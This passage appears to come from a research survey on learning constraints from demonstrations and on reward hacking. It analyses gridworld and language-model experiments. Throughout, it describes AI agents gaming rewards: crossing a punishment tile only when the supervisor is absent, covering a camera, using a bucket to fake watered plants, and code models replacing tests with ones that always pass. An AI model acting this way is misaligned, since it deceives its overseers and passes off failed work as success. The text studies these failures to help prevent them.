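Without some limit, the method has the useless solution of forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations. This always fits at least as well as any other constraint, and in the garden it would forbid 66 of the 76 state–action pairs. Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints when a new one reduces the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the model's predictions by less than a threshold, usually 0.1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that subtracts a penalty for the size of the constraint set.

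In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with hidden constraints on cells, actions and terrain features, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds from 100 demonstrations, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so an expert would hardly ever have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fitted the data closely, but many were false.

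In a second test, the researchers first learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, then had 16 volunteers walk round an obstacle on the floor there. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three clear ones. The method requires demonstrations with no violations. If a gardener slips into the bed once in a hundred walks, the method can no longer forbid that cell.

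### Learning constraints with a neural network

Listing every possible constraint is impractical when states are continuous, so *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses a network that scores each state–action pair from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. The first trains an agent to maximise the observed reward while avoiding pairs the network currently marks as forbidden. The second raises the network's scores for pairs the expert visits and lowers them for pairs the agent visits. An extra term favours high scores, so that as few pairs as possible are forbidden.

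In the garden example, the first agent would walk straight across the flower bed, and the network would learn to forbid the bottom row. The next agent would cross one row higher, and this would repeat until the agent walked around the bed like the expert. The robot has to trample each part of the bed before the network forbids it, so the method needs a simulator or flowers that the designer is willing to lose.

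On the LapGridWorld track, where an unconstrained agent collects points by stepping back and forth, the method needed only one recorded expert run to reach the expert's performance. It also reached expert performance with two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earned reward for distance covered. Moving backwards was easier for them, but the hidden rule forbade them to go more than 3 units in that direction. A baseline adapted from imitation learning did equally well on all these tasks.

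When the researchers gave the constraints learned from Ant to new robots, a simple point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs, only the main method's constraints let the robots match an expert. With either baseline's constraints, the robots committed no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the rule, apparently because those constraints forbade too much. A violation count of zero is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right rule.

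### Inferring the rule without breaking it

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid sending the agent into forbidden states by imagining the violations. Their method, CF-KKT, works in four steps:

1. It trains a model of how actions change the state, using only the expert's recordings.
2. It takes short stretches of the expert's behaviour, adds random changes to the actions and predicts the outcomes.
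3. It keeps the altered versions whose predicted return, including an estimate of later rewards, beats that of the expert's own actions.
4. It trains a constraint network to mark those versions as forbidden.

The paper proves a lemma that justifies the last step. Suppose the expert earns as much reward as the rules allow. If taking an alternative from the same state, then continuing in the best permitted way, would earn more, the alternative must break a rule somewhere, because otherwise the expert could have earned more by taking it. A second part of the training applies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations for an optimum under constraints, to the demonstrations. Roughly, if a small change would have raised the expert's reward, something must have blocked it.

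Zhang and colleagues compared the inferred forbidden regions with the true ones in four two-dimensional mazes. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap, CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE, a 2024 method that also receives recordings of possibly rule-breaking behaviour, averaged 0.425. For every method, the researchers counted the highest-scoring 15% of each map as forbidden, so this comparison tests where a method puts the forbidden region but not whether it forbids too much. When a planner used the maps, it spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas with CF-KKT and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even with the true map, it spent 0% to 6% of its time there, because the controller sometimes cut corners.

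In the harder tests, CF-KKT had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five simulated robots. The table shows averages over ten seeds for three of the tasks, counting the time steps with a violation in each 1,000-step episode.

| Task | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Return, ICSDICE | Return, CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | 87.5 | 2.8 | 1,257 | 1,130 |
| BlockedAnt | 82.3 | 15.3 | 2,265 | 2,449 |
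| BlockedHopper | 110.6 | 17.6 | 420 | 454 |

These are strong results for a constraint learner that sees only rule-abiding behaviour, although ICSDICE varied so much between seeds that its averages are imprecise. The final policies came from a separate training stage, which discarded recorded transitions that the network marked as unsafe. That step would be pointless if the recordings contained no violations, so only the constraint-learning stage seems to be free of unsafe data.

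CF-KKT also needs a known reward, and the accuracy of the alternatives it simulates depends on its model of the environment. That model is least reliable away from the demonstrations, which is where a shortcut lies. Small random changes to the expert's actions may also fail to produce a shortcut that requires a long and quite different sequence of actions.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) take a less strict approach in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. Their algorithm gives each state–action pair a value that combines expected reward with an assessment of safety, trading one off against the other.

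### A written reward as evidence

The designer's reward is also something a person produced for a particular situation, and a robot can draw inferences from it too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments the designer has in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true return of the resulting behaviour in training),

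where β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer wrote the garden's reward for a plain lawn. On a lawn without flowers, the robot would behave the same way whether the reward included a penalty for trampling flowers, a bonus for it or no mention of it, so the reward contains no information about flowers. A robot that later meets a flowerbed should be unsure what crossing it is worth. If it considers a penalty of 50, no penalty and a bonus of 50, the straight route could be worth −34, 16 or 66. A robot that plans for the worst case goes around the flowerbed, because that route is certain to be worth 10.

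Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid called Lavaland. Apart from the target, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The designer's reward ranked the target highest, then dirt, then grass, and had no term for lava. In the harder version, the robot observed only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The robot planned using the worst plausible reward at each step, and it entered lava less often than a robot that planned using the reward as written. The method did worse when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, since the classifier could classify lava as the target.

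The protection works only if the designer's test garden has no flowers. If the garden had flowers and the designer forgot the fine, the method draws the wrong conclusion. Suppose that β is 1/6, that the designer could have written the reward with or without the fine, and that the robot always takes the best route. If the true penalty for trampling is 50, the designer would omit the fine only 0.07% of the time, because omitting it lowers the true return from 10 to −34. If there is no true penalty, the designer would omit the fine 73% of the time. A robot that started with even odds would then put the chance that flowers matter at about 0.1%. This calculation also assumes that the robot knows which rewards the designer was choosing between, a requirement that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly.

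Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar bad ones. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

### When the expert had no choice

Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers both what an agent may not do and what it cannot do. In their example, a speed limit keeps a car below 100 km/h and a weak engine keeps its acceleration below 4 m/s². Combining the two is convenient for predicting the same car's behavior, but a robot that takes over from the driver may have a better engine.

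The garden calculation can include the possibility that the expert is unable to cross the bed. Suppose the prior probabilities are 10% that a rule forbids crossing, 10% that the expert is unable to cross, and 80% that the expert is free to cross. The first two explanations both predict that every walk goes around the bed. Ten such walks practically eliminate the third explanation and leave the first two at 50% each, and more walks around the bed would not change that split. An expert who doesn't know that the bed can be crossed would also produce the same recordings.

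*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping.

One experiment used four 20-by-20 grids with lava, where a simulated human demonstrated a route and a robot inferred a reward from it. *Regret* is the true return the robot loses compared with a robot that knew the human's real options. When the robot's list of the human's options contained all the real ones plus a better one the human lacked, the average regret was 0.228. When the list also left out some of the real options, the average was 2.059. The median was 0 in both cases, so most errors did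 no harm, but a few caused large losses, with regret as high as 24.7.

In the bad cases, the human chose the better of two poor routes, but that route was the worst on the robot's list. The robot believed that the human had turned down shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the human liked long routes and lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that a person had many options, and check them with that person. Their experiments inferred rewards, but the advice has a clear drawback when a robot infers constraints. Whenever it wrongly assumes that the expert had an option, such as using a plank too weak for a heavy gardener, it infers a rule against something harmless.

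### Shortcuts that nobody foresaw

An expert cannot turn down an option that does not exist yet. If someone cuts a gap in a hedge after the expert's walks were recorded, those walks are equally likely whether or not the owner would object to people using the gap. A designer who thought a rule against using it was 10% likely should still think so after seeing a thousand of those walks.

If the gap existed but the expert never noticed it, a constraint learner whose model includes the gap will infer that the expert rejected it, and will forbid it. This may prevent an exploit by accident, but the same inference would also forbid good strategies that the expert missed. The human player in the Atari experiments never tunnelled behind the bricks in Breakout, so a constraint learner could infer that tunnelling was against the rules.

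### Several rules, the same walks

Even when a rule exists, the demonstrations may fit many versions of it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. In the garden, a return-maximising expert would stay on the path under an absolute ban, a fine of 50, or any other fine above 6. The usual remedy is to assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data.

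The smallest set can leave out cells that should be forbidden. Forbidding only the three flower cells nearest the robot's side of the garden removes every route that earns more than 10 points. But nine other ten-step routes remain, which follow the top path past those cells, cut down through the rest of the bed, and earn the same 10 points as the expert's walk. The lemma in Zhang and colleagues' paper does not cover these routes because it applies only to alternatives that earn strictly more than the expert's. The expert's repeated choice of one route out of ten that earn the same is some evidence for a wider rule, but habit would also explain it.

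### Data that would separate the cases

Changing the situation would settle more of these questions than recording further walks in the same garden.

| Competing explanations | Data that would separate them |
|---|---|
| A rule, or an inability to cross | Walks by someone who is able to cross |
| A rule, or ignorance of the route | New walks after showing the expert the route |
| A rule, or habit | New walks from an unfamiliar starting point, or with a larger gain from crossing |
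| An absolute ban, or a fine | Walks where the detour costs more than the suspected fine |
| A ban on a few cells, or on all flowers | Other tasks and other gardens |

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the approach in the last row and combines demonstrations from experts who do several tasks with different rewards. Suppose a ball worth 30 points lies at the far side of the flowerbed, one step from the path. An expert who leaves it there has passed up a gain of 28, which is evidence about a cell that the original task left in doubt.

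New environments can also test a rule after a learner has inferred it. *ILCL* (2025) infers constraints that apply over time and transfers them to newly generated environments. This is a harder test than repeating the original task, because two rules that allow the same behaviour in one garden may allow different behaviour in the next. But the experiments gave every method the features relevant to the true constraint. In practice, a designer who has forgotten the flowers may not have given the robot a way to recognise them.

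Asking the expert often takes less work than arranging new demonstrations, but someone has to think of the question. Constraint inference can help even when it cannot identify the rule, because the higher-reward routes that the expert never took are good things to ask about.

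## Experiments in gridworlds

The garden calculations predict that a clone of a careful expert will start crossing the flowers once it trains on the observed reward. A small grid is a good place to test this because an experimenter can record every step and knows both scores exactly.

### What a small test needs

The grid must contain a shortcut that the agent can take and that gives more observed reward than the expert's route. The experimenter must also calculate a true score and never use it in training. The demonstrations must not include the shortcut. The experimenter should confirm this by counting actions as well as cells, because a shortcut can be a wrong move on a cell the expert visits, as in LapGridWorld.

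Freire and colleagues recommend keeping each diagnostic task as simple as possible and using it to test a single property, so that a failure has few possible causes. In the garden, that means comparing groups of agents whose training differs in one respect at a time. The table gives predictions for four groups, assuming that the clone goes straight 1% of the time and that reward training finds the best available route.

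| Group | Observed return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 10.06 | 9.56 |
| Cloned, then rewarded | 16 | −34 |
| Rewarded from scratch | 16 | −34 |
| Cloned, then rewarded, with a fence round the bed | 10 | 10 |

The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the reward. The third group shows whether starting from demonstrations delays the shortcut, speeds it up or makes no difference. The fenced group tests for forgetting, since further training can make a network lose what it learned from the expert. If the fenced robots also start to behave badly, the shortcut isn't the only cause.

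Final returns don't show why an agent took a route. A robot that stays on the path may never have entered the bed, or it may have crossed the bed and earned less. Three further measurements help to separate finding a shortcut from preferring it:

- The experimenter can log every use of the shortcut from the start of training. If there are none, the robot's choice of the path says nothing about its preference.
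- The experimenter can force the robot to take both routes equally often, train it on the results and then let it choose.
- The experimenter can change the price. A fine of 10 for crossing, for example, would make the path the better route on observed reward. A robot that went straight because of the reward should then return to the path, provided that it still tries the path occasionally.

The same measurements apply in reverse to an agent that always takes the shortcut, because it may never have tried the safe route.

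### The AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of grids that meet several of these requirements. Each grid is at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agent moves up, down, left or right for at most 100 steps. It normally loses 1 point per step, and reaching the goal cell, where there is one, gives 50 points. Each grid also has a *performance function*, a true score that the agent never receives. The two scores differ in the three grids below. In some of the others they are the same, and the difficulty comes from something else, such as a change of layout after training.

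In Boat Race, the agent should sail clockwise round a small ring of cells. Every second cell is an arrow tile, which gives 3 points whenever the boat enters it in the arrow's direction. Each step loses 1 point, so two steps clockwise gain 1 point overall. Stepping onto an arrow tile and back off it gains the same, so either behaviour earns 50 points in 100 steps. The true score is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise ones, which is 100 for sailing laps and 0 for going back and forth. This shortcut earns only as much observed reward as the intended behaviour, whereas the similar shortcut in LapGridWorld earns more.

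In Absent Supervisor, the shortest way to the goal crosses a punishment tile. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. Crossing the tile deducts 30 points from the observed score only when the supervisor is present, but always deducts 30 from the true score. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the return for each route, and the averages follow from these returns.

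| Behaviour | Observed, watched | Observed, unwatched | Average observed | Average true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes round | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Always crosses | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Crosses only when unwatched | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

An agent that always takes the shortcut earns less than a careful one, even in observed reward. The shortcut increases observed reward only for an agent that behaves differently in watched and unwatched episodes.

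In Tomato Watering, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The observed reward counts the plants that look watered, while the true score counts the plants that are watered. If the agent enters a cell containing a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and every plant looks watered. Laidlaw and colleagues tested occupancy penalties on a version of this grid with a sprinkler in place of the bucket.

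Leike and colleagues trained agents from scratch with A2C and Rainbow, two reinforcement learning algorithms that were recent at the time. They ran each algorithm 20 times per grid, for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. In all three grids, both algorithms learned to earn a high observed reward but scored poorly on the true one. The agents moved back and forth in Boat Race, took the short path when the supervisor was absent, and used the bucket.

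The researchers acknowledge that these tests can seem unfair, since an agent cannot know that the bucket is a trick and not an ingenious device that waters every plant at once. They reply that designers will often misspecify rewards, and that they want agents to follow the spirit of the reward. The objection is a good reason not to call the algorithms defective, but the results still show what this kind of training produces. However, the 2017 experiments cover only agents trained on rewards from scratch, not agents that learned from an expert. An expert in these grids would never turn the boat round, cross the tile or touch the bucket.

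### Large language models without training

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text. Each cell is a character, the agent is the letter A, and a language model writes out its reasoning before picking a move. They first tested four large models without training them on the grids. Each model played 100 episodes per grid, spread over five seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode. The prompt showed the current grid, the four moves and a short history, but did not describe the goal or the rewards.

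The table gives each model's average observed return, followed by its true return.

| Model | Absent Supervisor | Boat Race | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

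Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models already game the specification before any training on it. Much of their evidence has a simpler explanation. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. This earns at most 32 observed points on average, 9 fewer than going round, so it is a poor way to pursue reward. The models also had no information about what the tile did.

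In Boat Race, two of the models had negative observed and true returns. A boat that exploited an arrow tile would have a positive observed return, so these models failed at both the task and the exploit. In one episode, GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two cells after step 36 and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. But its average true return was 12.7, which means that it usually made some progress round the track. Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed almost perfect laps and came close to the maximum returns for half-length episodes, which are about 25 observed and 50 true.

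Tomato Watering gives the best evidence of gaming. GPT-5-mini's observed return was nearly four times its true return, and a model's observations show all the plants changing to watered when it enters the bucket cell. Even here, it is unclear whether GPT-5-mini understood that the plants were still dry.

A model can also get a high true score by accident. In a fourth grid, a tile sometimes shuts the agent down for the rest of the episode, and the agent should not disable the tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high true return of 41.3, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect and walked straight into it.

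The researchers also tested whether the poor results came from not telling the model its goal. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its goal in Boat Race was to complete laps, its true return rose from −9.1 to 22.0 and its observed return from −19.9 to 6.8. It remained well behind the Thinking model, which had no such instruction, so they infer that an unclear task is not the main cause. But the instruction helped a great deal, and because both returns rose, it seems to have made the model more competent at the task. The model was not trained in this test, so the result doesn't show whether stating the goal would change what a model learns from a flawed reward.

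### Smaller models trained on the observed reward

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) by reinforcement learning on the observed reward. They used GRPO, which compares rollouts within a group. The table shows the two larger models' average returns before and after training, again with observed return first.

| Grid | Model | Before training | After training |
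|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7B | −50 / −56 | About 25 / 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14B | −62.5 / −62.5 | About 40 / 25 |
| Boat Race | 7B | −24.2 / −23.1 | About 22 / 0 |
| Boat Race | 14B | −35.2 / −28.7 | About 22 / 0 |

The 7B result in Absent Supervisor covers only two of the three seeds, because the third made little progress. The 1.5B and 3B models also learned to hack the reward. In Absent Supervisor, their observed return rose while their true return stayed near zero, and in Boat Race they too ended up moving back and forth on one tile.

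Before training, neither grid had a gap as large as the one that appeared afterwards. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training on the observed reward caused the gap. That is correct, but the untrained models were not behaving safely. Most of them avoided the shortcut only because they wandered without reaching the goal, which scores −50 over 50 steps.

For the same reason, training raised the true return in every row of the table. Laidlaw and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if the true return falls below the starting policy's, so none of these runs qualifies, although the agents did learn behaviour that the designer did not want. A clone of a careful expert would start near the best true return, so its return could fall much further.

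Two further grids, in which the observed and true rewards are the same, are a partial check on the training method. In one, a lava lake moves between training and testing. All four model sizes learned to cope with this, so the method can teach a model to navigate a grid when the reward is accurate. In the other, the agent must cross an island without touching the water. The models up to 7B learned to head for the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Entering the water ends the episode, so it loses fewer points than wandering. One 14B run reached the real goal and scored about 45, but the other seeds did not reach it reliably.

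These experiments are small. Çağatan and Zhao ran three seeds at 7B and, because of the cost, stopped the 14B runs in Absent Supervisor and Boat Race before the results had settled. Each GRPO group contained only four rollouts. A route that the model takes 1% of the time appears in about 4% of groups, so training would rarely have compared an unusual route with the common one.

### Would more exploration help?

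Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. They argue that a language model is competent enough from the start to head for the nearest reward, so it settles on a shortcut before trying the safe route. They contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which fail because they lack experience.

The explanation fits the island environment, where reaching the goal gives far more observed reward than entering the water. An agent that tried both often enough should therefore learn to prefer the goal.

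It does not fit Boat Race. Laps and back-and-forth moves earn the same observed reward, so trying both would not teach the agent to prefer laps. Going back and forth is also easier to learn, because it requires the right move in only two cells, while a lap requires the right move in every cell around the track. An agent that discovered laps first might continue with them, but more exploration would only change how likely it was to settle on each behaviour.

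In Absent Supervisor, the 14B results contradict Çağatan and Zhao's statement that the models never discover the safe path. An agent that always crosses the tile cannot have a true return above 17. The 14B model averaged about 25, so it must have gone round the tile in at least a third of its test episodes. Its observed return was about 15 points higher than its true return, which is the gap for an agent that crosses once in every unwatched episode. Most likely, the model had found both routes and usually went round only when the supervisor was present.

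The 7B model also had a gap of about 15 points, but its lower returns are consistent with crossing in every episode and wasting a few steps. Exploration could help this model learn to go round when watched, which would raise its best observed return from 32 to 44 and its true return from 17 to 29. To reach the full true return of 41, it would then have to give up 6 observed points in every unwatched episode, and exploration gives it no reason to do that.

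The 2017 agents are further evidence against the explanation. Rainbow began with entirely random moves and gradually reduced their share over 900,000 steps, so it explored these tiny grids thoroughly. It still learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. The small language models scored near the minimum before training, so it is very unlikely that they failed because they were too competent at the start.

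Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies:

- An algorithm called GiGPO gives credit to individual steps by comparing different actions taken from the same state. It led to the same behaviour in Absent Supervisor and on the island.
- A prompt asked the model to consider unexplored parts of the grid. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first, but it converged on the shortcut once it had found it.
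- Extending the history from 2 steps to 10, so that the model could notice its own repetition, made no difference.
- A bonus for less predictable output had no useful effect at a coefficient of 0.01. At 0.1, the output became incoherent.

The researchers take these failures as a sign that the exploration problem is hard to fix. But the remedies all change how an agent searches or assigns credit, and none adds the missing rule to the reward. With the prompt, extra exploration only delayed the shortcut, so the agent seems more likely to have preferred the shortcut than to have failed to find the alternative.

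Gallego tested a remedy that does add information. After each attempt, a language model receives unexplained warnings marking the steps where it did something dangerous, then rewrites its own instructions for the next round. In Absent Supervisor, Gemini 3 Flash reached the full true return of 41 on all three seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a median of 25, although the paper's text credits both models with 41. Without the warnings, Claude's true return was 17 on every seed, while Gemini still reached 41 on at least two of the three. A language model can therefore find the safe route from observed reward alone, though Gemini had only nine episodes in which to discover that crossing raises observed reward when the supervisor is absent.

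Gallego also reports that, without warnings, reflecting on reward taught Claude to hack Boat Race. On the median seed, Claude's true return was −10, compared with 20 for sailing clockwise. But its observed return was also lower, at −5 compared with 10, so Claude misunderstood the task rather than exploiting the reward. The result does not support Gallego's broader claim that reflecting on reward leads models to justify reward hacking.

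### Shortcuts that take several steps

An experiment can also remove exploration as a factor, as *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does with a grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

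The researchers calculated the agent's policy by value iteration, which works backwards from the rewards. This method uses full knowledge of the grid, so inexperience couldn't make the agent miss a route. The agent blocked the camera when the calculation covered enough future steps. Its preference for this shortcut came entirely from the reward and the length of the planning horizon.

Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking* because it requires at least two steps. They train the agent to optimise only the reward for its next step, so that it gains nothing from preparing a later exploit. Since such an agent would normally be too short-sighted to finish the task, an overseer adds an approval score for each action, based on how useful it seems for the future. With this training, the agent pushed one box into the hole and did not block the camera. When the approval scores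 were less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task, but even with very noisy scores there was a planning horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

In this grid, the approval scores came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so they contained some of the information missing from the reward. Agents with longer horizons received the same scores and still blocked the camera, which is good evidence that the horizon matters. The method does not prevent a shortcut that yields reward in a single step, and it would also stop an agent from learning a good strategy that the overseer failed to recognise.

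### From good behaviour to the shortcut

None of these experiments begins with an expert's demonstrations. Çağatan and Zhao started from general language models that had not been trained on recorded walks through the grids, and they used only a weak KL penalty. Their results therefore show what a model that performs poorly at first can learn from a flawed reward, but not how quickly training on that reward can undo what a model has learned from an expert.

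The closest test of that is in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Its agents first learned in safe versions of four grids. In Tomato Watering, for example, there was no bucket, and in Absent Supervisor the supervisor was always present. The researchers then opened the shortcut and compared four kinds of agent over ten seeds:

- An ordinary learner continued training on the observed reward.
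- A second learner used the paper's filter, described below.
- A third trained on the true reward.
- A fourth stopped learning and kept its earlier policy.

The ordinary learners began to exploit the shortcuts even though they started with the same pretrained networks and stored experience as the others.

The filter checks a new experience when its reward differs from the agent's prediction. It trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without, and scores both according to what the agent had already learned to value. If the copy trained with the experience scores worse, the agent discards the experience. With the filter, agents did about as well as those trained on the true reward. In another version of one grid, a surprise bonus of 5 points did not interfere with the task, and the filter correctly let the agent learn from it.

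This is strong evidence that opening a shortcut can make a well-behaved agent misbehave, but it doesn't test an agent cloned from an expert. The agents learned by trial and error, so their experience included mistakes that a careful expert would never make. In the safe version of Absent Supervisor, agents were always punished for crossing the tile, so they had direct evidence of the rule. A designer also has to know about a shortcut to build a version of the grid without it. For the tomato grid, the researchers gave the filter a model of the environment that the bucket could not distort.

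No published study appears to have cloned an expert in one of these grids and then trained the clone on that grid's flawed reward. Boat Race would be a weak test, because a clone that sails laps already earns as much observed reward as the shortcut offers. Absent Supervisor would be a better one, since a clone of a careful expert would start at 41 on both scores and could gain 6 observed points by crossing in an unwatched episode, the same gain as in the garden.

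The result would depend on whether the clone can learn to act differently when unwatched. If it crosses equally often in watched and unwatched episodes, crossing lowers its average observed return, so training should keep it on the long route. If it can learn the difference, training should teach it to cross when unwatched, and its true return would fall from 41 to 29. The experimenter would therefore need to record watched and unwatched episodes separately.

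## Experiments with small language models

A language model that writes computer programs can take the place of the garden robot. Its demonstrations are worked solutions, and *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to predict each next piece of a solution, is behaviour cloning applied to text. The observed reward comes from automatic tests, which run the model's program on some inputs and check the outputs. The true reward depends on whether the program solves the problem. The shortcut, which a good programmer's worked solutions never contain, is to defeat the tests, for example by replacing them with a test that always passes, or by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers.

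In the garden, the straight route earned 6 points more than the expert's route, but defeating the tests earns only as much as writing a correct program. Cheating therefore earns more only on problems the model would otherwise have failed, which for a weak model is most of them. If a model solves 20% of problems honestly and can defeat the tests on all of them, cheating raises its pass rate from 20% to 100%.

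GRPO reinforces a rare shortcut most strongly on problems that the model can't solve. If a share s of the answers in a group earn the full reward and the rest earn nothing, each successful answer has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s). A single cheating answer grouped with 15 failures has an advantage of 3.9, like the single straight route among 16 in the garden. If 8 of the other 15 answers are correct, the cheating answer and each correct answer have an advantage of only 0.9. If all 15 are correct, the advantage is zero.

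### What the model may already know

Unlike the garden robot's clone, a language model may have learned ways to cheat on tests during *pretraining*, its initial training on internet text. Fine-tuning on clean solutions makes cheating less likely but doesn't erase that knowledge, so the model can still use a shortcut that no demonstration shows.

Models could also learn such shortcuts after pretraining, either from the instruction-following examples developers train them on, which are often unpublished, or from reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which many newer models have already had. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tried to rule out earlier reinforcement learning of this kind by choosing Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which date from late 2024, just before reinforcement learning with automatic checks became a standard part of training. Both models still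 tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step.

That result makes earlier reinforcement learning an unlikely source, but it doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction training. None of the experiments described here varied the pretraining text. A direct test would train two models from scratch, one on text without descriptions of cheating, and compare how soon each found the shortcut. Until someone runs that test, the role of pretraining is a plausible inference.

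### Countdown-Code

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task where passing the test and being correct are easy to measure separately. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It gets two short files, one with the problem and a space for the expression, and the other with the test. The model returns edited versions of both.

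The observed reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. An answer is a hack if it earns the observed reward but not the true reward. The prompt explains the rules of the game but doesn't forbid changing the test, and the observed reward doesn't penalize it.

The demonstrations came from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote about 16,000 solutions. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the tests returned with them, a common way to clean such data. About 1.2% of these, or some 190, were hacks. o4-mini had sometimes altered the test when it couldn't find an answer. The filter removed honest failures but kept successful hacks, because they passed the altered tests.

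The researchers first trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters using only reinforcement learning. Six improved at the real task without learning to hack. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack even though they had seen none of the o4-mini solutions.

The models that had resisted hacking then went through supervised fine-tuning on the 15,599 solutions, followed by the same reinforcement learning. Their hacking rate was still near zero when the reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B started to exploit the test within 100 steps and reached hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. So 1% contamination was enough to cause frequent hacking in some models, but not all.

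To check that the cheating examples were responsible for the hacking, the researchers removed them and repeated the whole procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any condition they tried. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to training on demonstrations that never show the shortcut.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct avoided hacking after fine-tuning on clean demonstrations, but this is weak evidence that such demonstrations protect a model, because it also avoided hacking without any fine-tuning. The paper does not report giving clean demonstrations to either of the two models that hack without them, which would be a more informative test.

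In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and then applied reinforcement learning. A higher share of hacks made hacking start earlier. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B ended at a hacking rate of about 19%, compared with the roughly 60% it had reached with reinforcement learning alone. The 1,900 clean solutions may have reduced hacking by making honest answers more likely. The two rates come from separate experiments, so other differences could also explain the gap.

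The same experiment suggests that the proportion of hacks in the training data matters more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on 15,599 solutions that included about 190 hacks, but reached about 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 solutions that included 100.

### Learned and invented shortcuts

The demonstrations also affected which shortcut a model used. After fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always replaced the test with one that accepts anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no such examples, changed the problem instead of the test.

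In one case the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10, and the target was 57. A solution exists (83 − 10 − 96/6), but neither model found it. The 7B model wrote in its reasoning that it could override the test, and did so. The 3B model reached 175 by adding and subtracting, wrote that the problem might contain an error, and changed the target to 175. That looks more like confusion than deliberate cheating. Both models received the same reward, so training would reinforce the behaviour whatever the reason for it.

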